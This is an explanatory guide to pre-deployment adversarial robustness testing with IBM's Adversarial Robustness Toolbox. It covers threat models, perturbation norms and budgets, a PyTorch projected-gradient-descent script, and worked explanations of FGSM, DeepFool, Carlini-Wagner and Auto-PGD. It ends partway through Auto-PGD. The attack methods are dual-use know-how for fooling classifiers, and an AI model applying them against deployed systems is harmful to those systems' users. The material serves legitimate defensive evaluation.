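# Testing machine-learning models for adversarial robustness before deployment with IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

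## What is adversarial robustness testing, and what is IBM's toolbox for it?

Adversarial robustness testing means checking a machine-learning model before release by attacking it. The tester searches for small or disguised changes to an input that make the model give a wrong output, counts how often the search succeeds, and uses the failures to decide what to repair. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library for this work. IBM started it, and the non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts it.

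A classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs of road signs might output "stop" for a picture of a stop sign. Someone could then make a copy in which every colour value is slightly higher or lower, by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person would still see a stop sign and struggle to tell the copy from the original, but the classifier might output "speed limit" for the copy.

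This particular sign is invented, but the effect is well documented. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes image changes too small for a human to see that still make a model assign the image to a class the attacker chose. According to the catalogue, researchers were already fooling simple spam filters in 2004, before the rise of deep learning. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to produce inputs that fool neural networks, using the gradient, the list of numbers saying how fast the model's error changes as each input feature changes.

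Ordinary testing would not have caught the stop sign. A developer normally holds back some labelled examples, runs the model on them and reports the share it gets right. Write C(x) for the class the model outputs on input x, and suppose there are n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is an average over inputs as they happen to turn up. The 32-by-32 picture has 3,072 colour values (three per pixel), and if each may move up or down by as many as 8 steps, it can take 17 different values. That makes 17³⁰⁷² possible copies, a number with about 3,780 digits, and the test set contains exactly one of them, the original. The model could be wrong on a vanishingly small fraction of the rest and no average over ordinary photographs would register it. Adding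 random noise would probably miss the bad copies too. An attacker searches for them deliberately, and needs only one.

A robustness test therefore puts a worst case inside the average:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) · Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. An input scores 1 only if the model is right on every permitted version of it, including the unmodified one. Testers can't try every version, so they run an attack and use its best attempt in place of the minimum. The attack may miss a version that the model gets wrong, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is.

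### The terms of a test

An *evasion attack* changes a trained model's input to make the model give a wrong output. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the paper that sets out ART's design, divides these attacks by their aim. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model outputs any class other than the original one, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class the attacker picked beforehand. Getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign is therefore harder than getting it misclassified as any other sign.

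Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attack uses the model's internals, including its gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, as a customer of an online service would. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its learned parameters. Real attackers seldom have access to the whole model, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. They explain that testers still run them to learn how the system holds up against the worst adversary it could face.

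"Small" needs a definition too. A *norm* is a measure of the size of a change, and three are in common use. L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature, L2 is straight-line distance, and L0 is the number of features changed. They can disagree wildly about the same pair of pictures. Rescale the road sign's colour values to run from 0 to 1, and compare the faint change described above, with every value moved by the full 8 steps, to a crude one that turns a single black pixel white:

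| Change to a 32×32 colour image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two changes are almost the same size in L2. The single-pixel change is about thirty times larger in L-infinity and a thousand times smaller in L0. The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker is allowed, measured by a chosen norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second, while an L0 budget of 3 allows only the second.

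Suppose a test uses 1,000 road signs. The model classifies 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 then finds adversarial examples for 530 of those 940. That leaves 410 correct, so the model's robust accuracy is 41% at that budget. The 60 signs it originally misread count as errors in both figures. The 41% would mean very little without the norm and budget, since the same model could score 90% at a tiny budget and zero at a large one.

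Evasion is one of four threats that ART covers. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the company's page on the project, describes the other three briefly:

- Poisoning changes the training data in order to control the model that comes out.
- Extraction steals a model by sending it queries.
- Inference attacks the privacy of the training data, for instance by working out whether a given person's record was in it.

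Poisoning happens before or during training, while extraction and inference take information from a model without changing its answers. None of the three changes a finished model's input to produce a wrong answer, as evasion does, and testing for them requires different methods. NIST's catalogue covers all four attacks. A draft of its new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

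### Where the toolbox came from

The ART code repository on GitHub dates from 15 March 2018, according to the software index ecosyste.ms' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, and IBM's researchers published their paper on the library the same year. The library at first covered only evasion, but IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* soon announced a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data.

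Version 1.0, released in 2019, mattered more to ordinary businesses. Until then the library had dealt with deep neural networks. Version 1.0 added support for conventional models such as decision trees and for tabular data, which is how companies store much of their information. Version 1.4 followed a year later and, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, was the first release to handle all four threats in one library. It also extended the library beyond classification to tasks such as object detection and speech recognition.

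According to Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, IBM handed ART over to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's body for artificial intelligence, in June 2020 as an "incubation-stage" project. It graduated in February 2022, and LF AI & Data's page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home*, lists it as a graduate project.

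ART is large for a robustness tool. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 such tools and found that ART had 109 contributors, 74 attacks and 37 defences, the most defences of any tool in the group. Only five of the tools, including ART, had changes to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026.

### How the toolbox works

ART has four main parts: estimators, attacks, defences and metrics.

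An *estimator* is a wrapper around a model that attacks use to get the model's predictions and gradients. Machine-learning libraries run models in different ways, so without a common wrapper, developers would have to rewrite each attack for each library. In the design Nicolae and colleagues describe, the basic classifier wrapper returns predictions and records the valid range of the inputs, so that an attack does not produce a pixel brighter than white. Black-box attacks need only this basic wrapper. White-box attacks also need an interface with two more functions, one that returns the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error) and one that returns the gradients of its scores for each class.

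This arrangement determines which attacks will run on which model. A neural network in PyTorch can supply gradients, so nearly all of ART's attacks for its type of data are available. An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradients, so only black-box attacks and a few written for trees are available. ART can also wrap a Python function that takes inputs and returns predictions, which lets a tester attack a model behind a web service without access to its internals.

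The wrapper also applies the model's preprocessing, such as subtracting a mean and dividing by a scale, and any preprocessing defences the tester has attached, before it passes data to the model. If the tester describes those steps wrongly, the attack runs against a different model from the one intended for release.

*Attacks* make up the biggest part of the library. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists more than fifty under evasion, counting separate versions of the same attack for different libraries. Most are for images, but others target speech recognition, video, malware detectors and tabular data. Some *defences* alter the input before it reaches the model (by JPEG compression, for example), some change how the model trains, and others try to detect adversarial examples as they arrive. The *metrics* estimate how sensitive a model is, typically by how large a change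 it takes to make the model err. Testers can calculate robust accuracy without a special metric by comparing predictions with the correct labels before and after an attack.

In a basic evasion test, the tester wraps the trained model in an estimator, creates an attack object with a norm and a budget, and calls the object's `generate` function on a batch of test inputs. The function returns changed inputs of the same shape. The tester then runs the model on them and counts how many it still gets right.

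ART works with models from PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and GPy. The documentation also lists TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, but recent releases show that this is out of date.

### Versions 1.18 to 1.20

Version 1.18.0 appeared around the middle of 2024. NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists Overload, a new attack on object detectors, and a single estimator for all PyTorch object-detection models, which replaces the separate ones for the YOLO and Faster R-CNN families. Test scripts written for the old estimators will probably need revising.

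Projected gradient descent is a standard white-box attack that takes many small steps and pulls the input back inside the perturbation budget after each one. Version 1.18.0 extended it to all norms and corrected the scaling of gradients for norms other than L2 and L-infinity. Results from earlier versions under those other norms are affected by the scaling error, so it would be prudent to rerun them.

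Version 1.19.0 followed around the end of 2024 and removed nothing. It added two evasion attacks, Steal Now Attack Later and Rescaling Auto Conjugate Gradient, and BEYOND, a detector of adversarial examples for PyTorch models. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0* also lists support for scikit-learn models with several outputs and a fix to how ART randomly positioned adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attack places in a picture.

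Version 1.20.0, from about July 2025, is the most likely to break an existing set-up. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, it dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, including tools and attacks that worked only with them. A team with an old TensorFlow 1 model must stay on version 1.19 or convert the model first. The release also added the GREAT Score, a measure of robustness that uses a generative model, and support for YOLO detectors from version 8 onwards.

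A small follow-up, 1.20.1, came out on 7 July 2025 and was still the newest version in June 2026, according to the download counter pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* and the release tracker releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* describes a security flaw in one of this version's model-loading components. Many people run older versions, as 1.20.1 made up only 62.8% of the quarter's downloads on pepy.tech's count. A test report should give the ART version because the attacks change between releases, and two teams running the same test on different versions can get different numbers.

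### The testing cycle

Robustness testing is iterative. For the road-sign classifier, a team would begin by stating who might want to fool the model, what they could know about it, and how far they could alter a sign or a photograph. This *threat model* determines the norm, the budget and the kind of access to test. The team then attacks the model and measures clean and robust accuracy on the same images. If robust accuracy is too low, they repair the model, perhaps by training it on adversarial examples, and attack it again. The second round has to include attacks designed to defeat the repair, because a defence that stops the original attack may do nothing against them. The team also has to measure clean accuracy again, since repairs often lower it. Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict its use, add other safeguards or go back for another round. ART supplies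 the attacks and measurements for that decision, but the acceptable level of risk depends on what happens when the classifier misreads a sign.

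## What must be settled before the first attack is run?

ART produces a plausible-looking number from almost any settings, so testers need to settle the threat model, the test inputs and the pass mark first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a written threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially easy to disprove, since an attacker who may change anything always wins.

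### The attacker's goal, knowledge and queries

The attacker's goal determines which mistakes count. A team might treat any misreading of a stop sign as a failure but not care if the model confuses two parking signs. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers of malware detectors may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Many ART attacks have a `targeted` setting for such cases. When it is `True`, the tester supplies the classes the attacker wants.

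Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even without seeing the model's parameters. The system may still keep a small secret, provided its owner can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

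The plan also needs a query budget for a black-box attacker. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) defines this as the number of queries after which an attack that has found no adversarial example counts as unsuccessful. A sensible budget is based on the real service's prices and rate limits. Sign-OPT, an attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) that needs only the model's final class, has a default limit of 20,000 queries, and ART's documentation recommends 40,000 for targeted attacks. If a service allows 1,000 requests a day, attacking one image could take 20 days at the default limit.

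### Which changes count, and how large they may be

Adversarial testing assumes that small changes leave an input's true class unchanged, but this assumption can fail at ordinary perturbation budgets. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures altered within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The audience largely made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures and a short list of possible answers are too little evidence to tell how often this happens, and Fort co-designed the defence under attack. A team can easily run the same check by showing altered images at the proposed budget to people who haven't seen the originals, and lower the budget if those people misread the images.

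The norm should match what the attacker can do. L-infinity suits someone who can tamper slightly with every pixel of a digital image. L0 suits features that are either present or absent. Tables and program files also need rules about which changes are valid. Several ART attacks accept a `mask` that confines changes to the part of the image the attacker can reach, such as the face of a sign.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that passes may still fail under those conditions, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure.

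Testers should always set the budget explicitly. ART's projected gradient descent attack defaults to an ε of 0.3, which on a 0-to-1 scale lets every colour value change by up to 76 of its 255 steps. Torchattacks, another attack library, defaults to 8/255 for the same attack, about a tenth as much.

### Which inputs, how many, and what counts as a pass

The test inputs should be held-out examples that resemble the inputs the model will receive after release. The team should select them before running any attack and check that they include enough examples of each important class. If a set of 1,000 road signs includes only 20 stop signs, each stop sign changes the stop-sign result by five percentage points.

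If robust accuracy is p on a random sample of n inputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 41% robust accuracy in the earlier example, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 images, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000.

Attacking more images takes longer, but how much longer depends on the hardware. *Projected Gradient Descent*, from the ART extension HEART, gives run times for one small image classifier. On a CPU, 1,000 images took just under an hour and 10,000 took over nine hours, while accuracy under attack barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.84%. On a GPU, the larger run took only about 25% longer. A thousand images is a reasonable start for estimating overall accuracy under attack.

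The team must put the pass mark in writing before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a team that sees a score of 57% will find reasons to set the mark at 55%. The mark should depend on how much harm a misclassification would do and how likely an attack is, and the team should also set a minimum accuracy on clean inputs. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are improbable and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If the system can refuse to classify an input, the plan should also state whether a refusal counts as a success for the attacker.

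Suppose the road-sign team requires 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and measures 61% on 1,000 images. With the margin of error, the range is 58% to 64%, so the team can't be confident that the model meets the requirement. It could require the lower end of the range to be above 60%, or test more images. The margin accounts only for chance variation in which images were chosen, not for the possibility that the attack was weak.

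### How ART connects to the model

With the plan settled, the tester wraps the model in an estimator. Old tutorials can mislead here, because the module names have changed. Nicolae and colleagues describe a wrapper called `art.classifiers.PyTorchClassifier`, which is now `art.estimators.classification.PyTorchClassifier`. Two settings and three functions matter most:

- `clip_values` gives the lowest and highest values an input feature may take, such as `(0, 1)`. A pair of arrays can set separate limits for each feature.
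- `preprocessing` is a pair of numbers or arrays: the first to subtract from the input, the second to divide the result by.
- `predict` returns one row per input and one column per class.
- `loss_gradient` takes inputs and labels, and returns a gradient of the same shape as the inputs: 3,072 numbers for a 32-by-32 colour picture.
- `class_gradient` returns a separate gradient for each class's output. With ten classes, that makes 30,720 numbers per picture.

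The wrapper for a model behind a web service is `BlackBoxClassifier`. The tester supplies the input shape, the number of classes, and a Python function that sends a batch of inputs to the service and returns the predicted classes as a matrix. Counting requests inside this function is the surest way to enforce a query budget, because some attacks' own settings limit only some of their queries.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists the type of estimator that each attack requires:

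| What the attacker can obtain | What the wrapper must provide | Examples of ART attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final class only | `predict` | HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, GeoDA |
| A score for each class | `predict`, returning scores | Square Attack, SimBA |
| Gradient of the loss | `predict`, `loss_gradient` | Fast Gradient Method, Projected Gradient Descent |
| Gradients for each class as well | All three functions | Jacobian Saliency Map Attack |

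An attacker in a lower row can also use the attacks in the rows above. A few black-box attacks, including one that rotates and shifts the image, require a neural-network wrapper even though they use no gradients. ART provides `BlackBoxClassifierNeuralNetwork` for them.

### A first script

The script below wraps a trained PyTorch model, runs projected gradient descent and prints the model's accuracy before and after the attack. It assumes that `model` returns one score per class, that `x_test` holds 32-bit floating-point images with values from 0 to 1, and that `y_test` holds the correct class numbers. The developers trained this model on inputs normalized by subtracting 0.5 and then dividing by 0.25.

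```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent
from art.estimators.classification import PyTorchClassifier

classifier = PyTorchClassifier(
    model=model,
    loss=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(),
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32),
    nb_classes=10,
    clip_values=(0.0, 1.0),
    preprocessing=(0.5, 0.25),
)

attack = ProjectedGradientDescent(
    estimator=classifier,
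    norm=np.inf,
    eps=8 / 255,
    eps_step=2 / 255,
    max_iter=40,
    num_random_init=1,
)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)

right_before = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
right_after = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

print("Clean accuracy: ", right_before.mean())
print("Robust accuracy:", (right_before & right_after).mean())
print("Largest change: ", np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max())
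```

The `&` excludes inputs that the model misread before the attack. This matters most when a tester omits `y`, because ART then uses the model's own predictions as labels. If the model already misreads a sign, the attack pushes the image away from that wrong answer and may push it into the right one.

An undefended model will usually do very badly under attack. In an official Adversarial Robustness Toolbox notebook, an image classifier labels 98 of 100 small photographs correctly, but only 1 after a projected gradient descent attack with a budget of 8/255.

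### The scale error

ART applies ε in the units of the inputs it receives. The same change of 8 colour steps therefore needs a different ε for each way of storing the picture:

| Inputs passed to the attack | Correct ε | `clip_values` | `preprocessing` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| 0 to 255 | 8 | (0, 255) | (127.5, 63.75) |
| 0 to 1, then minus 0.5 and divided by 0.25 | 0.125 | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

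If a tester copies ε = 0.031 from a paper that uses a 0-to-1 scale and applies it to images on the 0-to-255 scale, the attack can change each value by only about a thirtieth of one colour step, 255 times less than intended. Saving the results as ordinary 8-bit images then rounds the change away. The road-sign model, with 94% clean accuracy and 41% robust accuracy, would appear to have about 94% robust accuracy too, and the tester would wrongly report it as robust.

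A result like that should raise suspicion. The same mistake is harder to spot when the inputs have already been divided by 0.25. In that case 0.031 amounts to 2 colour steps instead of 8, so the attack still fools the model on some images and the inflated figure looks believable.

The safest approach is to pass the attack unnormalised images and let the wrapper normalise them. Real models often divide each colour by a different number. An example script for Foolbox, another attack library, uses 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so a single ε applied after the division would allow a slightly different change in each colour. The script avoids this by leaving normalisation to its wrapper. HEART has a similar example for 0-to-255 images, with `clip_values=(0, 255)` and `preprocessing=(0.0, 255)`.

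The last line of the script above catches these errors if the tester knows the scale of the inputs. On a 0-to-1 scale, it should print about 0.031. Even official code can mislabel the size of a change. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch* prints the average change as a fraction followed by a percent sign, so a 13.7% change would appear as 0.137%.

Budgets can also be too loose. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported an attack that cut a defence's accuracy to nearly zero at 8/255. Fort found that their code ran up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could climb to 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20%, but on a stronger version of the defence,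 so the two results aren't directly comparable. Comparing the final images with the originals would have exposed the error.

### Wrapping the whole pipeline

A deployed classifier usually includes other processing steps besides the network. The road-sign system might crop a camera frame, resize it, filter out noise and reject uncertain answers. Carlini and colleagues advise giving the attack access to the full system, because that is what a real attacker faces.

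Where resizing happens, for example, can greatly affect the result. The network in the official notebook takes pictures 224 pixels wide, but the photographs are 32 pixels wide. The notebook enlarges them inside the wrapper, so the attack controls 3,072 values, and the enlargement copies each one into a block of 49. If the tester enlarged the pictures first and attacked the bare network, the attack could set 150,528 values independently. It would find changes that nobody could produce by submitting a small photograph, and the model would look weaker than it is.

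One HEART example resizes its images before they reach the wrapper, which is fine for a demonstration. But if a deployed system accepts full-size photographs, an attacker would need a change that survives the resizing, and a test on resized copies can't establish whether one exists. Leaving a filter out of the test can make the system look more or less robust than it is, because the filter may remove some adversarial changes and cause new mistakes.

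In PyTorch, the tester can often build the resizing into the model with `torch.nn.Sequential(resize, network)` and wrap the combination, so that gradients flow back to the original picture. For a filter attached to the estimator, such as JPEG compression, ART by default estimates the gradient as if the filter had left the input unchanged, according to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor*. This approximation is rough for a mild filter and can't work for resizing, which changes the number of pixels. If part of the pipeline can't supply usable gradients, the tester can put the whole pipeline in one Python function, wrap it in `BlackBoxClassifier` and attack it using only its outputs.

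## How do attacks use a model's gradients to find inputs that fool it?

A gradient-based attack adjusts a neural network's input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the network's parameters to lower it. Backpropagation, which calculates the gradients used in training, can also calculate the gradient with respect to the input. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image of a road sign, one backward pass shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each of the 3,072 colour values. Testing the values one at a time would take 3,072 extra predictions.

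### A linear model attacked by hand

Take a classifier with three features, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. It calculates the score

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1

and outputs class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) belongs to class 1 and scores 0.9, so the classifier gets it right.

The gradient of the score is the list of weights, (2, −3, 1), so an attacker can lower the score by reducing a and c and increasing b. An L-infinity budget of ε lets every feature move by ε at once, which lowers the score by 2ε + 3ε + ε = 6ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 0.15, and any larger budget flips the answer. At ε = 0.2, the attacked input is (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which scores −0.3.

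This is the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature. In the example, the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs are (−1, +1, −1). Feature b matters three times as much as c, but an L-infinity budget charges nothing extra for moving c as well. In a targeted attack, y is the class the attacker wants and the plus becomes a minus, since the aim is then to reduce the loss for that class.

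ART provides the method as `FastGradientMethod`. For an L2 budget, it scales the gradient to length ε, keeping its direction. Nicolae and colleagues describe how ART can also try increasing budgets and stop at the first success. With steps of 0.1, it would stop at 0.2 in this example, although a budget just above 0.15 is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the damage grows with the number of features. If a linear model has n weights with an average size of m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are all about equal in size, the noise typically shifts the score by εm√n, so for a picture with 3,072 values the attack moves the score about 55 times as far. When Goodfellow's team tested the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a 0-to-1 scale.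 That is a large change, although people could still read the digits easily.

### A fixed budget or the smallest change

The fast gradient sign method works within a fixed budget, while other attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, calls these two families *fixed-budget* and *minimum-norm* attacks.

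For the linear model, the smallest change in L2 is the straight-line distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. That distance is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

0.9 / √(2² + 3² + 1²) = 0.9 / √14 ≈ 0.24

The answer differs for each norm:

| Norm | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Resulting input |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.15 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.35) |
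| L2 | 0.24 | (0.471, 0.493, 0.436) |
| L0 | 1 feature | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) |

Each of these inputs scores zero apart from rounding, and a slightly larger change in the same direction moves it clearly across the decision boundary.

A fixed-budget attack gives robust accuracy at one budget. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, so the tester can use one run to calculate robust accuracy at any budget in that norm by counting the correctly classified inputs whose distance exceeds the budget. A tester can also turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by repeating it with different budgets, but this takes more computing time.

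### Why deep networks need many steps

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one step is enough. A deep network's gradient changes as the input moves. Adding one term to the example shows what can go wrong:

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1 + 10 · max(0, b − 0.45)

The new term is a rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks. It is zero until b passes 0.45, so the starting input still scores 0.9 and has the same gradient. The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.2 again produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), but this now scores 0.2 and the attack fails. A bigger step would do worse, because increasing b beyond 0.45 raises the score.

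*Projected gradient descent* takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the perturbation budget if the step took it outside. For L-infinity, the projection resets any feature that has moved more than ε to the nearest allowed value. For L2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε. With α = 0.06 and ε = 0.2, the attack on the modified model goes like this:

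| Step | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

After step 3, b is above 0.45 and its gradient has changed sign, so step 4 reduces it. The same step would take a to 0.36 and c to 0.26. Both values would be more than 0.2 from where they started, so the projection puts them back at 0.40 and 0.30. The attack succeeds within the same budget at which the single-step attack failed.

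A real network made of such units consists of a huge number of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input crosses significantly more of these pieces when it moves in the fast gradient sign direction than when it moves in a random direction. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. It also means that the gradient at the original input becomes inaccurate especially quickly along the path a one-step attack takes.

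### Random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even though a better adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore often run the attack several times, each from a different random point within the budget, and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. In ART's `ProjectedGradientDescent`, `eps_step` sets the step size, `max_iter` the number of steps and `num_random_init` the number of random starts. If `num_random_init` is 0, the attack starts from the original input.

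Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps matter. They trained a network on adversarial examples of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with a budget of 8 colour steps:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
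| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overstated this model's robustness by at least 10 percentage points. Restarts also made the attack stronger. On a similarly trained model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with 20. With 100 steps and 20 starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%, but that attack takes 2,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with 40 for the 40-step attack with one start.

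The same team also started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. The team conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than projected gradient descent. The evidence came from a handful of images and the team's own models, and later tests on other defences found large exceptions.

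### DeepFool

*DeepFool* is a minimum-norm attack that applies the linear model's distance formula repeatedly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the exact solution for a linear classifier with score f and weights w:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

In the first example this gives a change of about (−0.129, +0.193, −0.064), the L2 solution in the table above. For a deep network, DeepFool does the following:

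1. It treats the network as linear around the current input, using the gradients in place of the weights.
2. For every other class k, it estimates the distance to the boundary as |Zₖ − Z꜀| / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Z꜀‖, where c is the original class and Z is a class's *logit*, its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities.
3. It moves the input to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the network still outputs the original class, it recalculates the gradients and repeats the process.

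The result often lies almost exactly on a boundary, so DeepFool ends by enlarging the total change slightly, by 2% in the original experiments. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool's changes were on average about 2 to 3 times smaller in L-infinity, partly because the fast gradient sign method had to use the same ε for every image in a dataset, and that ε had to be large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On some datasets, no ε let it fool the network on every image, as in the example with the added unit. DeepFool always moves towards the boundary that looks nearest and can miss a closer one, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true distances to the nearest boundary.

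### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a slower and more thorough minimum-norm attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It combines the size of the change and the attacker's goal in one quantity to minimise. In the L2 version that Nicolae and colleagues give for ART, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ) + κ, 0 )

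where δ is the change to the input. The second term is zero once the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. This *confidence* setting is zero if any misclassification will do. A higher value produces a larger change but a more decisive error, which is useful if rounding or compression might undo a marginal one.

The constant c sets the weight of success relative to the size of the change. In the linear example, let class 0 be the target with a fixed logit of zero, let class 1 have the logit s, and set κ to zero. Minimising the formula then lowers the score by 7c, but no further than the boundary. At c = 0.1 the score falls only to 0.2, so the attack fails. At about c = 0.129 it reaches the boundary, with the same L2 change of 0.24 as before. If κ is 0.5, the score must fall to −0.5, and the change grows to 1.4/√14, or about 0.37.

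A larger c would do no harm for this linear model, but in a deep network it makes the early steps move towards any misclassification, regardless of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. In their main comparison, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. ART's `CarliniL2Method` sets these two numbers with `binary_search_steps` and `max_iter`, and low values can make the model look more robust than it is.

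The attack also has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid pixel. This avoids cutting off values that go out of range, which can leave the search stuck at the limit.

### Auto-PGD chooses its own step size

Projected gradient descent depends heavily on its step size. The attack jumps over good solutions if the steps are too large and may stay near its starting point if they are too small. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced *Auto-PGD*, which adjusts the step size as it runs. The tester still sets the norm, the perturbation budget and the number of steps.

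Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range of a feature. In a 100-step run it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

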